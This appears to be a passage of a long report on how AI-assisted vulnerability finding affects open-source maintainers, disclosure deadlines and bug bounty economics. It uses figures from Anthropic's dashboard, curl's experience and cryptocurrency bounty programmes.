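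Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and describes the steps on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Claude searches a project's code and lists possible flaws, called candidates. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce each candidate it receives, judges how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainers if the flaw is real. The maintainers write and release a fix. Anthropic publishes the details once the disclosure window closes. It also sends some candidates to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

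| Stage | What Anthropic counts | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Candidates that an outside firm has checked | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | Reviewed candidates that the firm judged real | 6,009 |
| Reported | Flaws sent to maintainers: 1,862 after outside review and 3,225 directly | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | Reports that maintainers have answered | 3,635 |
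| Patched | Reported flaws with a later fix that Anthropic knows of | 629 |

Some of the dashboard's terms are easy to misread. "Disclosed" means that Anthropic has told the maintainers about a flaw, not the public. The confirmed flaws, 94.2% of those reviewed, include duplicates and bugs that maintainers will probably never fix. "Patched" is slightly ambiguous. On the main page it means that maintainers have released a fix, but the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) requires only that a patch has "landed", which could mean that it has reached the main branch but not yet a release.

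Human review is the slowest step before a report goes out. When Anthropic launched a new scanning service on 8 October, it had over 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By 2 November it had roughly 8,000 to 9,000 more candidates and had reviewed a few hundred more. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its remaining candidates at its pace at the time. The same calculation with November's figures gives 4.2 years. Neither number is a forecast, because many candidates will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes.

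Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the full report. Nobody can work out the report from the fingerprint, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and check that the text hasn't changed. The ledger is weaker evidence of when Anthropic found a flaw, because the date beside each entry comes from Anthropic's own records.

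### More fixes and a growing backlog

Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, copied the dashboard's early figures into an email to the oss-security list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). His copy lets readers compare the dashboard's figures on two dates 164 days apart.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
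| Known fixes | 97 | 629 | +3 |
| Reports without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |
| Share with a known fix | 6% | 12% | |
| Projects | 281 | 680 | +2 |

The share of reports with a fix doubled while the number without one tripled, because Anthropic kept sending about seven reports for every fix it learned of. If maintainers kept fixing flaws at the same rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

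The pace of fixing has improved, though, from about 1.6 known fixes a day in the early months to an average of 3.2 a day since then. The earlier figure relies on Garrity's estimate that the first 1,596 reports took roughly 60 days to send. Some of the rise was bound to happen because fixes come later than reports, so it doesn't prove that maintainers have become faster.

Anthropic probably misses some fixes, because maintainers may repair a flaw without replying or publishing an advisory, as Linux developers often do. Someone at Anthropic then has to notice the change. Anthropic also found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them, so its total was lower in November than in October. The figure of 21 reports a day excludes these duplicates, so maintainers received more than that.

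Many reports are also too recent to expect a fix, but this explains only part of the backlog. Even if all 629 known fixes were for the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have no known fix after more than five months. The true number of unfixed flaws could be lower if Anthropic later withdrew some of those reports or missed some fixes, or higher if some of the 629 fixes were for newer reports.

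Finally, the flaws vary in severity. The encryption library wolfSSL has 13 public CVE numbers from the programme. One is for a critical flaw that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website, and two are for flaws of low severity. Two of the 13 numbers refer to the same finding, so the number of CVEs doesn't show how many flaws were fixed. The headline totals also leave out what would be the most useful figure, the share of serious flaws fixed within 90 days, broken down by the month they were reported.

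### What a report costs the people who receive it

Maintainers have answered 71% of Anthropic's reports and fixed 12% of the flaws. Most maintainers can evidently be reached, so the main delay comes after they read the report. They also receive reports from others. OpenSSL's developers said in August that their security inbox had grown from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, according to Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If each takes two hours, handling them would take up most of a full-time job before anyone writes a fix.

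Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, study who pays for this work. "Bugonomics" is their name for the costs and incentives involved in finding, proving and fixing flaws. They argue that language models have made suspected flaws cheap, which moves the shortage to the people who check reports, review patches and ship releases. Their formula for the cost of one accepted fix is, in simpler notation:

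```
cost per accepted fix = (G + V + R + T) / (N × s)
```

G is the cost of generating candidates, V of checking them, R of preparing patches and tests, and T of the maintainers' review and release work. N is the number of candidates, and s is the share that are real security flaws. A better model lowers G, but if it also produces more false candidates, V rises and the total cost may not fall.

The paper's examples suggest that G is already small. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs that produced several dozen findings, including a much-publicised flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most about $417 to $833. In a separate project, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox, and 22 of them described real vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour needs half an hour to two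 hours to check each report. Checking all 112 would therefore cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per real vulnerability, which is comparable to the cost of finding one.

The paper makes clear that those hours and wages are assumptions, and two of its three authors work for Bynario, which has its own AI-assisted security project. But the argument only assumes that expert time costs more than computing, which is fairly safe. It also explains why a finder and a maintainer can disagree about whether a campaign is going well. The finder sees a success at a low cost, G, while the maintainer bears T, often by working unpaid in the evenings.

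Pesoli and colleagues propose that whoever runs the search should also pay for checking the reports and fixing the flaws, and that open-source projects should measure accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. Suppose a finder sends 100 unchecked reports, of which 20 are real. A maintainer who spends two hours checking each report and five hours fixing each real flaw needs 300 hours to produce 20 fixes. If the finder sends only the 20 real reports, each with a tested patch that takes three hours to review, the same 20 fixes take the maintainer 60 hours.

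Anthropic meets this standard for the 1,862 reports that outside firms checked. Maintainers have to check the 3,225 it sent directly. If those reports are as accurate as the reviewed ones, fewer than 200 are false, but the firms were asked to look at serious candidates first, so the two groups may differ. Even at an hour each, checking all 3,225 would take about 80 working weeks.

Some maintainers prefer to receive reports without human review because they get them sooner. Anthropic launched OSS Scanner for them in October. Maintainers who sign up receive results as soon as a scan finishes. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with confirmed serious reports. That condition is sensible, but it leaves out the projects with the largest backlogs.

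For other projects, Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with the maintainers before it sends a large batch. This keeps maintainers from getting more reports than they can handle, but it leaves real flaws unreported for longer. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and Anthropic had reported only 1,862 through that route. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates, and Anthropic may have reported others directly, but it acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are still waiting because of limited capacity. No disclosure deadline applies to these, since the deadline is counted from the date of the report.

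### Three policies, and which one applies now

Articles from May 2026 give Anthropic's deadline as 90 days, but its policy page now lists deadlines of 30 and 45 days. Anthropic announced the change on 16 November in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The shorter deadlines apply only to flaws reported from 1 January 2027, so they cover none of the 5,087 reports on the November dashboard. If Anthropic reports a serious flaw on 31 December 2026, the deadline is 31 March 2027, two months later than if it reports the flaw the next day.

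The other changes follow the same schedule. Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30, and will wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, down from 45. The table compares Anthropic's new rules, from its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, with those in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

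| | Google Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | None |
| Extension | 14 days, if a fix will be ready by then | 14 days, if the maintainer is making progress; more for exceptionally difficult repairs | Not applicable |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days, plus up to 3 | 7 days, plus up to 7 | May publish on credible evidence |
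| Delay between fix and full details | 30 days | Usually 30 days | No fixed period; usually waits for consent |
| Help for downstream projects | Public notice within about a week of the report | Tries to warn all affected projects when a problem is widespread | No specific provision; may inform government bodies and coordinators |

OpenAI and Anthropic both expected AI to find far more flaws, but they drew opposite conclusions about disclosure deadlines. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) defended open-ended timelines because bugs might become more numerous and complex, and so need more time and closer cooperation to fix. Seventeen months later, Anthropic shortened its deadlines, reasoning that one model is increasingly likely to find what another has found. Both predictions came true with the PHP flaw, which was unusually hard to fix and which several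 groups found.

A flaw's severity rating matters more under Anthropic's new rules because it determines which deadline applies. When Anthropic and the maintainer disagree, Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's rating, so an overworked maintainer could gain 15 days by rating a flaw "medium". Garrity reports that Claude tends to rate flaws higher than the outside firms do, and complains that Anthropic doesn't publish the measurements behind its ratings. With those measurements, outsiders could tell whether a maintainer lowered a rating because it was too high or to get more time.

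A deadline's effect also depends on whether the finder enforces it. Garrity found that ten of Anthropic's reports had passed 90 days without publication by June, and that 168 more were due to do the same within a month. In November the company was still holding serious flaws past their deadline, and it told the maintainers affected that it would publish after 30 more days. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

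Project Zero has been much stricter. It extended its 90-day deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, which were given 216 days. Yet its *Reporting Transparency*, a list of recent reports, showed six flaws past the deadline and still unfixed on 3 November 2026, the oldest reported on 17 March. Five of the six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, which shows that even a wealthy company with its own security researchers can miss the deadline.

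### Should a finder announce that a report exists?

Project Zero started this list as a trial in July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, it names the recipient, the product and the deadline, and keeps everything else secret. Willis hoped this would help downstream projects, which could then ask the original project what was coming and prepare to adopt the fix. Someone who maintains a copy may get no other advance notice. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises anything similar.

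Attackers can also use the notice to decide where to search. Willis considered this harmless because Project Zero withholds any information that would materially help someone find the flaw. That was reasonable in 2025, and still is for an entry that lists only "Windows". But Chainguard's AI model found the PHP flaw within hours of the company hearing that something was coming in PHP. In October 2026 Project Zero listed two reports about openh264, a single video library from Cisco, which an attacker could have a model examine far more thoroughly than an operating system.

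Naming a broader product would tell attackers less, but maintainers of other software that contains openh264 would not know that the notice concerned them. A private warning is probably safer for a small library with known downstream users, although Project Zero usually avoids such warnings for fear of leaks.

### Would a 30-day deadline help?

Anthropic's reasons for shorter deadlines are that other people are now more likely to find the same flaw and that AI can help maintainers write fixes faster. Another reason, from Google's experience, is that recipients work faster when they face a firm date. Google Project Zero observed that one company's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another company doubled the frequency of its security updates. Both companies had paid staff whom managers could move to security work, but a volunteer maintainer may have no spare hours.

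If a volunteer misses the deadline, publication gives attackers the details of a flaw that users can't yet fix. Anthropic's record for a published flaw can include technical details and the steps to reproduce it, because outsiders need the original document to check the hash. Google Project Zero has long argued that publishing unfixed flaws does little harm, but its argument concerned a small number of flaws, which attackers would find hard to exploit and the vendor would normally fix soon after the deadline.

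These conditions are much less reliable now. Project Zero published 95 flaws without a patch over eleven years, whereas Anthropic probably has several hundred reports that are more than five months old and have no known fix. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox also show that models can do much of the work needed to turn a bug report into an exploit. There is little reason to expect a project that hasn't fixed a flaw in five months to fix it quickly after publication.

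Keeping a flaw secret doesn't protect the users of an abandoned project, though. Anthropic has had no answer to 1,452 of its reports. If nobody is going to fix a flaw, users need to know about it so that they can switch to other software or disconnect the affected software from the internet. Publishing helps most in these cases and does the most harm when maintainers are working steadily but need more time.

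Whether a shorter deadline lowers the average risk depends on the flaw and on the maintainers, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose every project now takes 90 days to release a fix. With a 30-day deadline, some would finish in 30 days, but the rest would still need 90, so their flaws would be public and unfixed for 60 days. Suppose also that once a flaw is public, someone prepares an attack at a daily rate of 0.1, as in the earlier example of a visible fix. The last column shows how many projects must speed up for the shorter deadline to lower the average risk.

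| Pace at which someone prepares an attack while the flaw is secret | Projects that must speed up |
|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 99% |
| A daily rate of 0.01 | 55% |
| 50% in 30 days | 25% |

In the middle row, users' risk falls from 59% to 26% if the project speeds up, and rises to almost 100% if it can't. The example ignores any extension of the deadline and the time users take to install the fix. Still, it suggests that 30 days is a good deadline for a flaw that anyone with a current model can find, and a bad one for a flaw that is hard to find in a project with few developers. Anthropic sets its deadlines by severity rather than by how hard the flaw is to find, and even a critical flaw can be very hard to find.

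Project Zero's list gives some idea of how many projects could meet the deadline. On 3 November it included 57 closed reports from 2026 with a fix time. The median was 42 days, and 19 of the 57 took 30 days or less. Open-source projects outside Google were much faster. The Linux kernel, the FreeType font library and the image library libheif received ten reports between them, and closed nine within 30 days and the other in 31. However, the list excludes slow cases that are still open, and each of these projects received only a few Project Zero reports. The list shows that 30 days can be enough to handle one well-prepared report, but it doesn't show that 30 days is enough when a project receives thirty in a month.

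A 30-day deadline for PHP's memory-limit flaw would have expired on 10 September, and the 14-day extension would have ended on 24 September, one day before the PHP team proposed a repair. Anthropic's policy would have allowed a further delay because the repair was so complex. The final deadline would therefore have depended on the finder's judgement, which is probably unavoidable, but maintainers can't plan around it.

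Anthropic's shorter wait between a fix and publishing the full details leaves open-source software only slightly less protected, because attackers can already work from the public fix. The shorter wait matters more for closed-source software.

### Paying for repairs

A well-staffed project can fix many findings of this kind quickly. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, and credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the bugs it dealt with in Firefox 150. Over the 164 days to 2 November, Anthropic learned of 532 fixes across all the open-source projects it had reported to. The comparison isn't exact, because Mozilla counts bugs from every source and knows about all its own fixes, but the difference is too large to be explained by counting alone.

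Mozilla's result also depended on its existing automated testing system, which its engineers connected to the model. That system ran test cases, removed duplicates, tracked bugs and checked patches before release. The engineers also have the authority to ship a new Firefox. Anthropic has similar advantages with its own software, where it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability, so this number is little indication of how difficult the repairs were.

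Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can. Mozilla's developers valued these patches, along with small test cases and demonstrations of the flaw. The dashboard's totals don't separate fixes that used a suggested patch, so they can't show how much time the patches saved. Someone must still check that each patch fixes the flaw and doesn't break anything else. Pesoli and colleagues accept that a maintainer can do this for one fix, but warn that a hundred would be hard to understand. They recommend that each patch come with a test, an explanation of how it changes the program's behaviour, and a note on what else it might break.

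Companies have also begun to pay for repairs together. Poireault describes five schemes launched between May and July 2026:

| Scheme | Who started it |
|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat |
| Athena | Chainguard |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation |
| Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance | Fintech Open Source Foundation |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA |

Lightwell is backed by $5 billion and focuses on the versions that Red Hat's business customers run. Akrites offers critical projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process. Its roughly 20 founding members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), so some of the companies that produce the reports are helping to handle them. Anthropic also works with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers sort reports, and offers eligible maintainers six free months of its Claude Ultra subscription.

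Money will help most with work that a newcomer can do, such as checking reports, writing tests and adapting a finished fix to older versions. It will help less when only a few people understand the code, as with PHP's memory handling. Training another expert takes months or years, so donations made in the summer of 2026 could not have helped much with that repair. They may help more with the next one if projects use them to pay people to stay.

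Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of security, told Poireault that banks had used advanced AI models to find flaws they were not equipped to fix. A bank can at least pay someone to repair the open-source code it uses and offer the fix to the original project. Small projects that copied that code may get neither funding nor a report of the flaw. Anthropic typically won't scan a fork through OSS Scanner unless it differs clearly from the original and is important enough to qualify on its own, so maintainers of most forks will still have to watch the original for fixes.

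## Bug bounties when reports are cheap: curl, HackerOne and cryptocurrency rewards

A bug bounty is a payment to the first person who reports a valid flaw under a project's rules. It mostly rewards finding flaws, which language models have made much easier, and seldom pays for checking reports or writing fixes. In 2026 several well-known programmes cut their rewards or stopped paying.

### curl: false reports, then too many good ones

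curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Its bounty ran from April 2019 to the end of January 2026 on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards in that time.

In the early years of curl's bug bounty, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, Stenberg said when he announced the end of the bounty. In one week that December, curl received twelve reports through HackerOne and confirmed none (Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*). The next month, seven arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Many of the reports were "AI slop", confident descriptions of flaws that a language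 model had made up. Stenberg also complained of people who argued at length that a trivial finding was critical but never helped to fix anything. He hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to invent flaws.

HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node.js and Rails, and found that their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Bounties alone therefore can't explain curl's problem, and Stenberg could not say why curl suffered more.

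Reports dropped after the bounty ended, but curl had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so either change could have caused the drop. Stenberg decided the move was a mistake. GitHub emailed the full text of each private report, which could leak it, and gave the team no way to publish the invalid ones. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. Reports then reached a record level, and most of them were good. The table uses the ratios in Stenberg's posts and in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), with the number of reports in 2024 set at 100.

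| Period | Reports | Share confirmed | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 15–16% | 15–16 |
| 2025 | 200–250 | Under 5% | Under 13 |
| Spring 2026 | 400–500 | 15–16% | 60–80 |

In 2025 the maintainers read at least twice as many reports as the year before and probably found fewer real flaws. By spring 2026 they had four or five times as many real flaws to repair as in 2024. By November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as in all the years the bounty ran.

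Ending the bounty may have helped reduce false reports, though the models also improved during those months. It did not hold back true ones, because many finders wanted something other than money. AISLE, which sent most of the reports in curl's long September queue, had publicised its curl findings as flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic had missed (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*). Luna Tong at Anthropic reported the year's most serious curl flaw on 15 September, also without a bounty. The curl team confirmed it within hours, shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six, and shipped the fix on 14 October along with 21 others.

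The share of confirmed vulnerabilities can also make reports look worse than they are. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that its suggested patch would have created the reported vulnerability. Although only 11% of the reports described vulnerabilities, 91% identified a real problem that needed fixing. When Stenberg described the batch, eleven of those problems had not yet been fixed.

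### A month off, then public reports

curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports at all between 1 July and 3 August. Stenberg ignored the one that reached him by email. Because curl assigns its own CVE numbers, it has to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but none came up. Customers with support contracts still got help, and no worried company bought a new contract. In Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, he calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

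The pause clearly helped the maintainers. Its effect on users is harder to judge, since attackers could keep searching for flaws during that month, and Stenberg said it was too early to know whether any had benefited. Reports were still infrequent in mid-August, but the queue was long again by early September.

curl made a more lasting change on 26 October. It now asks people to report flaws of low and medium severity on its public issue tracker, and keeps only high and critical ones private. Over 90% of earlier submissions had quickly turned out to be below high severity. Outsiders can now help to judge a report and test the fix. Whenever curl announced a batch of fixes, people with AI tools already searched them for omissions, and Stenberg would rather they did so before the release. A public list also lets finders see that someone has already reported a flaw, which should prevent some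 duplicates.

The drawback is that attackers have longer to read about an unrepaired flaw. With an eight-week release cycle, they could have most of two months. Stenberg accepts this for minor flaws. He dismisses the danger that someone will post a serious one by mistake, because finders almost never understate what they have found. A bigger risk is that an attacker may combine several flaws, since severity levels rate each flaw on its own. GLM 5.3, for example, needed two flaws to break out of Firefox.

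### The Internet Bug Bounty and other programmes that changed

The Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions in spring 2026. Software companies financed it and HackerOne ran it, and it had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said that AI was increasing the "coverage and speed" of discovery and referred to the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. HackerOne was describing a surge in valid reports, whereas curl had ended its bounty because of false ones.

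HackerOne was less clear in May, when a spokesperson said the company was still reviewing the programme and did not directly answer whether AI-generated reports had contributed to the pause and to lower rewards. The spokesperson said reward levels adjust automatically to sponsors' contributions (Blizine, 2026). Falling contributions may therefore have been part of the problem.

Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, lost its bounty as a result. It had relied on the fund since 2016 and has no budget of its own for rewards. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* says the project still accepts reports through HackerOne and handles them in the same way. Node.js lost its bounty even though it didn't have curl's problem, as HackerOne's figures had shown no surge of reports there.

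On 1 October, Google suspended the bounty for its own open-source projects until 2027 because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). By then, Stenberg was saying that slop had practically disappeared at curl. Google had still been paying between $100 and $31,337 per flaw while curl paid nothing, which fits the idea that prizes attract careless reports, though two projects are too few to prove it.

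Other programmes have moved money from routine findings to difficult ones. In July GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half. A critical flaw now earns $10,000, down from $20,000–$30,000 or more, while members of an invited group can earn at least $30,000 (The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier*, 2026). Google raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and reduced standard rewards for Chrome. It paid a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026 (ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*). Large companies are still willing to buy flaws, and the cuts have fallen mainly on findings that many people can now make and on volunteer projects that depended on donations.

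### How PHP sorts its reports

PHP's security team described its work in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), published a week before the PHP2Shell release. Since 1 July, the team had published 15 CVEs, about one for every seven reports it rejected, although two reports can share a CVE and the team still had a backlog.

The team uses OpenAI's restricted security model, Daybreak Red, to trace a reporter's proof of concept through PHP's code and check whether the claimed harm is possible. It also uses the model to group reports that reach the same underlying fault by different routes, and to help decide which reports to read first. A person then tries to reproduce the problem, sets the severity, and writes or reviews the patch.

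Grouping probably saves the most time. Ten reports of one fault need only one repair, but they may describe different symptoms, so someone has to recognise that they belong together. AI can't remove the human part of the work as easily. Daubois notes that ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. The team therefore asks for the smallest script that triggers the problem, the exact version of PHP, and an account of what an attacker would gain. Reporters most often neglect the last, though it decides the severity.

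Getting a CVE number can cause a further delay, because projects that rely on GitHub to assign them sometimes wait weeks for a review. PHP avoids this wait by assigning its own.

### What happens when searching gets cheaper

A small model shows why cheap searching puts pressure on a bounty. A project pays a prize B for the first valid report of a flaw. There are n hunters, each of whom spends c on the search, finds the flaw, and has an equal chance of being first. Each can expect to win B/n on average, so another hunter will join as long as

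```
B/n > c
```

Hunters keep joining until n is about B/c, when the last one barely breaks even. With a prize of $5,000 and a triage cost of $100 per report, the results are:

| Search cost per hunter | Hunters | Duplicate reports | Total triage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 | 4 | $500 |
| $100 | 50 | 49 | $5,000 |
| $10 | 500 | 499 | $50,000 |

The hunters together spend $5,000 in every row. Most of the project's money goes to the winner when searching is expensive, and to reading duplicate reports when it is cheap. Real numbers would be lower, because hunters choose different targets and stop once a fix is public, but cheaper searching would still shift the project's spending toward reading duplicates.

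A project can discourage hunters by lowering the prize. Halving it, as GitHub did for many flaws, halves the number of hunters if the search cost stays the same. If that cost also falls to a tenth, there will be five times as many hunters as before. curl still had hunters when it paid nothing, so the prize is not the only reward. The winner also gets credit, which a security company can use in its advertising. If that credit is worth $500 and the search costs $10, 50 hunters will take part without any prize.

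The calculation is different for false reports. Sending a model's unchecked output, which has a chance q of being right, pays whenever q times the prize B is more than the cost of sending it. With a $5,000 prize and a one-in-a-thousand chance, each report is worth $5 to the sender, so anyone who can produce one for less will make money on average. The project spends about $100,000 on triage for each real flaw it gets this way. These reports are worth sending only because of the prize, so removing it should reduce them much more than it reduces true reports.

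### When a hunter could steal the money instead

A flaw in a smart contract, a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain, may let the finder take all the money it holds, while a flaw in curl usually can't be turned directly into cash. Bounties for smart contract flaws are therefore much larger. Immunefi, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, recommends paying 10% of the funds at risk for a critical flaw, and projects usually set a maximum.

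The largest payments have gone to people who reported flaws in bridges and similar systems that hold many users' money in one place. Wormhole, a bridge that moves tokens between blockchains, paid $10 million in 2022 to a bug hunter known as satya0x. Weeks before the report, thieves had used a different flaw to steal more than $300 million from Wormhole. Aurora, a network connected to the NEAR blockchain, paid $6 million the same year for a report of a flaw that had put more than $200 million at risk. In 2024, the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap offered up to $15.5 million for reports of flaws in a new version of its contracts.

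Even Aurora's reward was less than 3% of the money at risk. A maximum makes the share smaller as a project grows. This is what a 10% rule pays when the project caps rewards at $1 million:

| Funds at risk | Reward | Share of the funds |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $200,000 | 10% |
| $10 million | $1 million | 10% |
| $200 million | $1 million | 0.5% |

Capping rewards is reasonable because the money in the contract belongs to users, and the developers may not have $20 million to give away. A reward also does not have to match the proceeds of theft. Most finders would not steal, and a thief risks prison, has to launder the money, and may find that exchanges freeze it. The reward has to make careful work worthwhile and leave the finder feeling fairly treated. It will rarely persuade someone who is beyond the reach of the law and willing to steal to report a flaw instead.

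Duplicate discoveries make this harder because they lower the expected reward for reporting a flaw without reducing what a thief can take. If ten people find the same flaw in the $200 million contract, an honest finder can expect a tenth of the $1 million reward, or $100,000, while the first to attack before the fix can still take the whole $200 million. A cryptocurrency project therefore has more to lose from slow triage than curl does. It also has more to lose from cutting its bounty to keep out bad reports, since a single good report could be worth more than the project spends on triage in many years.

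### Who pays for a flaw in a copy?

A bug bounty covers the software listed in its terms, which usually excludes other people's copies. Google's open-source programme, for example, covers the latest versions in Google's own repositories and in a few selected repositories elsewhere. Programmes on Immunefi list the contracts they cover, often by blockchain address, so the same code at another address needs its own bounty.

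Suppose a project fixed a flaw last year, but ten other projects run copies of its code without the fix and hold $3 million each. The original project will pay nothing for a report because its own contract is safe. Unless the other projects offer bounties, someone who warns them earns nothing, while a thief could take $30 million. Even a project that offers a bounty may refuse to pay because the flaw was already public. This exclusion is common, but it makes little sense when the flaw still endangers users' money.

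If the original still has the flaw, the finder can claim the original's reward. Finding every copy and persuading its maintainers to act is extra unpaid work, and warning them may break a promise of secrecy the finder made to the original project. The projects that run copies have more reason to pay than the original does. If each of the ten put 1% of its holdings into a common fund, the fund would have $300,000 to reward someone who warned them all. They would have to agree on this in advance, though, and an unmaintained copy has nobody to agree for it.

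curl has found one way to charge for protecting old versions. In September it prepared repaired releases of three old branches, with over a hundred backported patches between them, for paying customers only. That works when a company depends on an old version and knows it. It leaves out everyone who runs the same version without a contract.

### Changes to the rules

Requiring proof, which shifts work back to the finder, is the easiest reform to defend. PHP and curl both ask for a way to reproduce the problem. Mandiant applies the same check internally. After its agents found more than 100 critical flaws in two days during one investigation, its staff reproduced them and removed the false and duplicate ones, *Policy Pulse* reported. But proof is now less effective at filtering out duplicate reports of real flaws because, according to Stenberg, writing a demonstration takes "just a prompt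 or two". Requiring proof also means that a project's private tracker holds more working attacks, so a leak does more damage.

A small deposit, which the sender loses if the report is false, would deter unchecked reports. In the example above, a sender whose reports are each worth $5 on average would lose about $15 on each with a $20 deposit. A careful hunter who is right half the time would forfeit an average of $10 per report, which is little compared with a $5,000 prize. Stenberg rejected a related idea, an entry fee, because international payments and disputed charges are a burden and some people with real findings would be unable or unwilling to pay. Refunds would make people more willing to pay but add to the burden of handling payments. Cryptocurrency projects could try deposits more easily because their hunters can already send and receive coins.

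Projects have more experience with reputation limits. Node.js has introduced a minimum Signal, HackerOne's score for the quality of a person's past reports, and GitHub reserves its best rewards for invited hunters. A project might want a score that is hard to reset because curl's reporters stopped admitting that they used AI soon after it began to ask, and someone it banned could open a new account the next day. But most of curl's reports come from people who have never reported to it before, and a strict limit would shut out some of them, including a beginner who has found something serious. If the flaw is in financial software, that person might then look for another way to profit from it.

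Paying for fixes addresses the shortage that HackerOne described. The Internet Bug Bounty already devoted 20% of its payments to repairs, and Google has pointed bug hunters towards its Patch Rewards programme, which pays for security improvements to open-source code. The main difficulty is that the sums are small. The fund's $1.5 million over 14 years comes to about $107,000 a year. If 80% had gone to repairs, all the projects together would have received about $86,000 a year, less than one experienced engineer costs in many countries. Some of the patches Anthropic sent to curl were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the report and write the fix. Paying for maintainers' time would therefore probably achieve more than paying outsiders for each patch.

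Splitting a prize among everyone who reports the same flaw would take some of the luck out of bounties. If the project made silence until the fix is out a condition of payment, later finders would also have a reason to stay quiet. But average winnings would still be B/n, so splitting the prize wouldn't reduce the number of hunters. It would also encourage people to report under several names, as some bounty hunters were already doing in 2017.

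Code4rena, which runs contests to find flaws in cryptocurrency code, has used a formula to discourage this. A serious flaw with n finders earns each of them this many shares of the prize money:

```
10 × 0.9^(n − 1) / n
```

A sole finder gets 10 shares, but one who reports under two names gets 4.5 for each, or 9 in total. Using two names becomes profitable when someone else has found the flaw too. Two finders who use one name each get 4.5 shares apiece, but if one of them uses two names, that person gets 5.4 in total and the other gets 2.7. With cheap AI searches, most easy flaws will have several finders, so a project that splits its prizes among them will also have to check who they are.

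## Zcash, 2026: a flaw that could have created counterfeit coins

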